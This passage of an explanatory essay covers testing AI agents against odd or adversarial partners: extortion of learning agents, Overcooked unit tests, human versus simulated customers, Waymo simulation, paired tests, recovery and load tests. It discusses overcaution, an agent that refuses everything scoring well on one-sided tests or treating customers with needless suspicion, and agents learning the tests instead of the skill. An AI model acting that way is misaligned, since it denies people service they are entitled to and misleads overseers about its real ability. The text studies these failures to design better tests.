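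But other players can train an agent that adapts to strange behavior. In *extortion*, one player makes cooperation the other's best choice but keeps most of the benefit. Using the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from earlier, suppose the extorter cooperates 60 percent of the time after the agent cooperates, and always defects after the agent defects. If the agent always cooperates, it averages 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 points, which is more than the 1 point it would get by always defecting or the 1.7 it would get by alternating. The extorter averages 3 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.4 = 3.8 points.

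Weis's team showed that this can happen with learning agents:

1. They trained an agent against the fixed strategies, and it learned to find a good response during a game.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. They paired two agents that had learned extortion and let both keep learning. Each pushed the other toward cooperation, and they became increasingly cooperative.

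The third step is encouraging, but it depends on both sides having learned to extort and continuing to learn. A deployed agent may be more like the frozen one, especially if its developers update it rarely while customers can try new tactics every day. The experiments also cover only the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent has two moves and can see exactly what the other player did.

In-context learning handles partners with unfamiliar strategies and could help with those who change halfway through an encounter. The agent can still do well with ordinary partners, although it may lose some points while it works out whom it is dealing with. The bigger problem is that people who notice the agent adapting can exploit it. A shop agent that learns to calm angry customers with discounts is responding well to each complaint, but it also teaches customers to complain to get discounts. Developers can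 reduce this problem by setting fixed limits on discounts, refunds and other concessions, while letting the agent freely adapt its explanations, timing and division of work.

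## How can graceful handling be tested?

An average score is a poor way to tell whether training an agent for strange partners has worked. Suppose an agent gets through 300 trials without a failure. An agent that fails 1 percent of the time would still do this about once in 20 attempts (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so testers can rule out a 1 percent failure rate with only about 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a failure rate of p with that confidence takes about 3/p trials without a failure, which is 300,000 trials for a rate of one in 100,000.

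A failure that happens once in 100,000 rides would happen several times a week at a large service. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, which would mean three or four such failures a week in that state alone. Across the United States, it was already giving 500,000 paid rides a week in March, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, which would mean five.

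Waiting for rare failures to turn up is also slow. Suppose an oddity occurs once in 10,000 rides and the car mishandles it one time in ten. Testers would have to watch about 300,000 ordinary rides for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. They could get the same chance from 29 trials by staging the oddity, but they would have to think of it first.

### Unit tests for a cooking agent

Knott and colleagues staged oddities in the Overcooked kitchen. They had first tried having people play with their agents, but people differed so much that useful results would have needed huge samples. So they borrowed the *unit test* from software engineering, a short check that a program gives the right output for one particular input. They made their tests as follows:

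1. List situations that might cause trouble, such as a partner who has just started learning or has temporarily stopped playing.
2. Turn each situation into one or two exact starting positions where the right action would be obvious to a person, and set a time limit for it.
3. Vary details that shouldn't matter, such as where the players stand, because a learned agent may behave quite differently when they change.
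4. Watch trained agents play, play with them in unusual ways, and add tests for any new problems.

The team sorted the tests by what the agent needs to know. In a *state* test, the right action is the same whoever the partner is. In a *partner* test, the right action depends on what the partner is doing. A *memory* test also requires the agent to remember the last several moments.

| Category | Situation | What the agent should do |
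|---|---|---|
| State | A finished soup is sitting on a counter | Deliver it |
| State | A dish or onion that the agent needs is on a counter | Pick it up |
| State | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it down |
| State | The agent starts in an unlikely place | Play normally |
| State | The counters hold an unlikely number of objects | Play normally |
| Partner | The partner blocks the dispenser the agent needs | Take the object from a counter instead |
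| Partner | Both hold the same object, but the partner is closer to using it | Put its own object down |
| Partner | The agent is blocking the partner | Move out of the way |
| Memory | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's jobs |
| Memory | The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's jobs |

The researchers designed four new kitchens and wrote new tests for them, to avoid tests that suited only the kitchens they had practiced on. They scored each agent by its success rate over 50 trials. No learned agent scored above 65 percent.

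A cook that followed a hand-written planning program did much better, scoring 86 percent on the state tests, 95 percent on the partner tests and 75 percent on the memory tests. This suggests the tests are reasonable, but the memory score is odd because the program had almost no memory. A cook that always does the next useful job will often take over from an absent partner without noticing that the partner is gone. Passing a memory test therefore doesn't prove that an agent has worked out what its partner is doing.

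The tests were most useful when their results differed from average reward. Knott's team trained some agents with *diverse starts*, beginning each training game from a situation in a recorded game between two people. The team also measured each agent's average reward with 20 simulated partners it hadn't played with before. Diverse starts raised the test scores in nearly every comparison. But average reward stayed level for agents that had trained with imitations of human players and fell for those that had trained with planning programs, so a developer who looked only at average reward would have had no reason to keep the method.

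Conversely, training with a mixture of imitators and planners raised average reward considerably compared with training with imitators alone, but hardly changed the test scores. The reward probably rose because the 20 partners used to measure it were half imitators and half planners.

Knott and colleagues caution that even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent is robust, because nobody can list every situation. They call their conclusions about particular training methods preliminary, and they trained every agent for a single kitchen. Their 65 percent ceiling dates from 2021, and newer training methods may well have raised it.

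They also discarded situations with no clear right answer. If the partner is empty-handed, for example, fetching a dish and fetching an onion can both be sensible. Such cases were fairly rare in the kitchen but are common in conversation. The researchers suggest accepting any of several reasonable actions. For a shop agent, listing the unacceptable ones may be easier. When a customer tells a bizarre story, the agent may ask a question, wait or carry on with the order, but it may not cancel the order or give away stock.

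### Simulated customers are too easy

Developers usually test language-model agents with customers played by another language model, because testing with real people is slow and expensive. Two studies from 2026 used real people instead on τ-bench, a set of 165 airline and retail service tasks. The benchmark automatically checks whether the agent succeeded, mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one.

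Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers, with three separate groups covering all the tasks. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 percent.

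The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by giving complete information early and reacting politely when something went wrong. GPT-4o, one of the simulators, differed from people in these ways:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a new approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

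To compare simulators, the researchers scored how closely each one matched people on measures like these. If M is the simulator's figure and H is the human figure, the score is

match = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o's politeness score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. The overall index averages four groups of such scores with two other scores. One measures how closely the agent's success rates with simulated customers match its success rates with people, and the other measures how closely the simulated customers' ratings match people's ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The groups of people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with one another.

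A simulator that makes the agent fail more often isn't necessarily more realistic. The agent succeeded less often with four simulators built specifically to imitate users than it did with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' trouble following the task instructions. When the team told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits moved closer to human ones, but its overall index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

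In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five. Each person attempted four of these tasks with the GPT-4o agent.

American participants succeeded in 45.2 percent of their tasks overall. They did worse than the simulated customer on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, succeeding 39.0 percent of the time, and better on tasks where it had always failed, succeeding 30.8 percent of the time. Part of the second difference may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that completes a task 20 percent of the time has a 33 percent chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the tasks the simulated customer always failed were probably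 hard rather than impossible.

The choice of simulator also affected the score. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0 percent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. That difference is larger than many of the improvements developers hope to detect.

An average over all users can hide a group that the agent serves badly. Speech that is unusual to the agent may be normal for a large group of its customers. In the American sample, speakers of Standard American English succeeded in 50.6 percent of tasks and speakers of African American Vernacular English in 39.4 percent. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, though only 22 people in that age group spoke the vernacular. The simulator's results also matched those of vernacular speakers less closely.

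Simulated and human customers also exposed different faults. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 percent of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5 percent of those with people. They blamed the customer for 62.2 percent of the failures with people. An agent that handles confusion well might have prevented some of those by noticing a missing detail and asking for it, so developers shouldn't dismiss them as the customer's fault.

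Participants in both studies were trying to complete an assigned task, and nobody asked them to joke or probe. If simulators miss this much of ordinary human behavior, there is little reason to trust their imitation of pranksters without checking it against real ones. The earlier results for simulated customers who ramble or lose patience have the same weakness.

The automatic scoring also needs checking. When Zhou and colleagues asked people how their conversations had gone, participants called 70.6 percent of the officially failed conversations successful and 33 percent of the officially successful ones failures or only partial successes. A test of graceful handling should also record separately whether an agent finished the job or correctly refused a request the rules didn't allow, because a single pass mark can't distinguish the two.

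Simulators are still useful for running thousands of conversations at low cost. Zhou's team recommends using them for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking of agents stays the same. Seshadri's team recommends using several simulators. To test responses to strange behavior, testers should ask some of the human participants to tease, interrupt and mislead the agent.

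### Rare events on simulated roads

Testing how driverless cars respond to people jumping in front of them would endanger volunteers, so companies rely heavily on simulation. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes scenarios drawn from recordings of public driving, recordings of events staged on a closed course, and scenes that engineers build from scratch. Waymo also runs some physical tests on the closed course. One testing program contains thousands of simulated scenarios in which the car must brake or steer immediately to avoid a collision.

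In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), 48 percent of the scenarios involve a possible conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist, and the rest involve another vehicle. Waymo compared the list of scenarios with events its cars encountered on the road with a test driver on board. The list already covered most situations where the car had to respond to someone else's action. The situations it missed were the more valuable finding, because nobody had thought to include them.

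The same paper shows why testers have to look beyond the main score. A proposed software release had more simulated contacts than the previous one, so a count of contacts alone would have favored the old release. But the old release had passed by closely where the new one braked and slowed down, and passing closely looks riskier. The new release still met Waymo's criteria, and Waymo made no changes to its testing program.

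Simulation becomes harder when the car does something different from what it did in the recording, because other people would have reacted differently. If a simulated car slows for a pedestrian and the car behind it follows its recorded path, the two will collide even though a real driver would have braked. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo simulates these reactions with models of how people avoid collisions, based on real crashes and near misses. The paper acknowledges that differences in how people react can decide whether a simulated contact happens.

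Such models suit drivers who want to avoid a crash, but they may not reliably predict people who want to get in the way, such as the man who kept leaping in front of a Cybercab or the one who traps Waymo cars with cones.

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a newer tool that generates whole scenes instead of replaying recorded ones. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a very large collection of videos and produces interactive 3D environments. The tool generates both camera images and the distance measurements from a car's laser sensors (lidar). Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way across the road.

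Engineers can change a scene with a written description, rearrange the road and signals, or set how other road users behave. They can also replay a real drive with a different decision by the car. Waymo says this can show, for example, whether a car that yielded could safely have driven more confidently. Engineers can therefore look for excessive caution, which rarely shows up in crash statistics. The tool can also turn ordinary dashcam or phone footage into a simulation, so a bystander's video of a strange incident could become a test.

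Waymo says long simulated scenes are harder to compute and keep stable, although a more efficient version of the model helps. This matters because the men who blocked Amina's car stayed for several minutes, and a scene that ends after a few seconds can't show whether the car drives on once they leave. The announcement also gives no measurements of how closely the simulated people behave like real ones, and a simulated pedestrian or elephant may look right but move wrongly.

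Engineers can use staged tests to check a simulator's accuracy. They could have an actor on a closed course repeatedly step toward a slow car, run the same encounter in simulation, and compare when the car brakes and how long it waits. Close agreement on a few dozen staged events would give some reason to trust the simulator on similar events that are too dangerous to stage.

### Scoring both errors together

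Realistic tests can still reward the wrong agent if they contain only one kind of oddity. If agents should refuse every strange request in a test, as in the false-accusation tests described earlier, an agent that refuses everything scores best. Testers can avoid this by writing pairs of cases that start the same way but call for different responses.

| How both cases begin | The agent should go along | The agent should hold firm |
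|---|---|---|
| A colleague blames the site's certificate for an outage | The certificate has expired | The certificate is valid |
| A customer says an employee promised a refund | The order notes record the promise | The notes show that the employee refused |
| Staff say they have elected a new boss | The overseers confirm the vote | The overseers know nothing about it |

In each pair, the agent can find the deciding fact if it looks, and it gets credit only if it handles both cases correctly. If an agent can't tell the cases apart and refuses each with probability r, its chance of getting both right is r(1 − r), which is never more than 25 percent. A score well above that shows the agent is responding to the evidence instead of the strangeness. The figures here are illustrative, and the last column assumes that errors within a pair are independent.

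| Agent | Harmless cases right | Hostile cases right | Average | Both right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trusts everyone | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Refuses everyone | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Refuses half at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Checks the evidence, imperfectly | 80% | 95% | 87.5% | 76% |

Some pairs of test cases should have the same answer, such as a pedestrian who stumbles into the road and one who jumps into it as a joke. These pairs test whether the agent treats someone less safely because it is suspicious of them.

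Paired tests contain equal numbers of hostile and harmless cases, but real encounters are not evenly split. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 odd encounters are hostile probes, and a detector flags 95 percent of the probes and 20 percent of the harmless cases. It flags 19 probes and 196 harmless cases, so only 9 percent of its flags are right. Catching every probe would barely improve that share, but flagging only 2 percent of harmless cases would raise it to about half.

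Whether 9 percent is acceptable depends on what the agent does after a flag. If it asks a ten-second question, the 196 false flags take about 33 minutes of innocent people's time in total. If it transfers each person to a human for a ten-minute wait, they take almost 33 hours. Testers should score the agent's whole response, including how long it delays people, and not just the detector.

### After the oddity ends

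None of the ten situations in Knott's test suite has a partner who stops behaving strangely and starts cooking properly. A recovery test needs three stages: ordinary behavior, strange behavior, and ordinary behavior again. Testers should also run a comparison from the same starting point in which the behavior stays ordinary throughout. The difference between the two runs in the last stage shows how much service the agent still loses after the strange behavior has ended.

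Suppose an agent normally needs eight messages to book a train. A customer jokes for a while, then asks for a ticket. The agent has recovered if the booking takes eight more messages, but not if it takes 14 because the agent keeps asking for confirmation.

Testers should vary the length of the odd period. In the earlier drone example, the drone's confidence took far more normal actions to recover after a long run of surprises than after a single one, unless old evidence faded. A test with only one surprise would have missed this problem. Testers should also switch to a new person after the odd period, to check that a customer who arrives just after a prankster gets ordinary service.

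An agent can recover too quickly, because strange behavior may pause without ending. One of the men blocking Amina's car stepped away briefly and then came back, so a test should include similar pauses. Someone probing an agent may also behave well just long enough to regain its trust. Repeating the cycle several times shows whether the agent can resume work each time without conceding a little more.

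### When every agent asks for help at once

Most tests run one agent at a time, with a human who answers promptly, so they don't reproduce the kind of backlog that stopped Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout.

Hubbard gives a rare measure of normal demand for remote help. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times, or about four times per 100 rides. That is an average of 1.2 requests a minute across the state, but a three-month average is almost no help in estimating demand during the worst ten minutes. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so demand grew with the distance driven, including miles with no passenger.

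Suppose requests arrive at a rate of a per minute for T minutes, and staff can answer c per minute, where c is less than a. Requests pile up at a rate of a − c, and the last one to arrive waits

(a − c) × T / c = (a/c − 1) × T

Suppose 30 requests a minute arrive for ten minutes, and the staff can answer five a minute. The queue grows to 250, and the last car waits 50 minutes. If requests then return to the normal 1.2 a minute, clearing the queue takes about 66 minutes, so the ten-minute disturbance disrupts the service for well over an hour.

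The formula depends only on the ratio of a to c, so halving the number of requests shortens the longest wait as much as doubling the staff. Either change cuts it from 50 minutes to 20. A system that recognized 15 requests about the same closed road and let one employee answer them all could shorten the wait even more.

A load test should send requests that share a cause, because independent requests rarely arrive together in numbers large enough to overload a system. Testers should raise the rate until the system fails and record both the longest wait and the average. They should also cut the connection and see what the agents do when no answer comes, including where the cars wait.

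The staff need testing too, because people with hundreds of requests to review may start approving plans without looking. Testers can mix in a few clearly unsafe plans and measure how many of these the staff approve as the queue grows. Companies that transfer difficult customers to human agents can run the same test with conversations.

### What to record after release

Once an agent is in service, its developers need records to work out why it reacted as it did. For each odd encounter, the log should record what the agent observed, which explanations it considered, and how likely it thought each one was. It should also record what the agent did, how long the person waited, and when normal service resumed. If the agent asked for help, the log should include when the answer came and whether it changed anything. These records may include children's faces or customers' private details, so the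 company should limit who can see them and how long it keeps them.

Developers who review only the flagged encounters can learn how many flags were wrong, but not how many probes the agent missed. In the illustrative case above, there is one missed probe among 785 unflagged encounters, and a random review of 100 of them would have only a 13 percent chance of finding it. Reviewers should still check a random sample, since it would reveal a common kind of miss, but to find rare ones they also need complaints, unexplained losses and reports from bystanders. They should also review cases where people gave up on a booking or walked away, because there is often no other evidence that an agent was too suspicious.

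Some findings are too urgent for a monthly review, as the two Waymo collisions with the same towed pickup showed. When one agent encounters something seriously unexpected, the others should quickly get at least a warning to slow down or avoid that place.

Each confirmed failure can then become a new test, with several variations so that the developers don't fix just one sequence of events. Knott and colleagues expected their test suite to grow this way. The developers should keep some of the new cases out of training so they can tell whether the agent has learned to handle that kind of oddity or only learned the tests.
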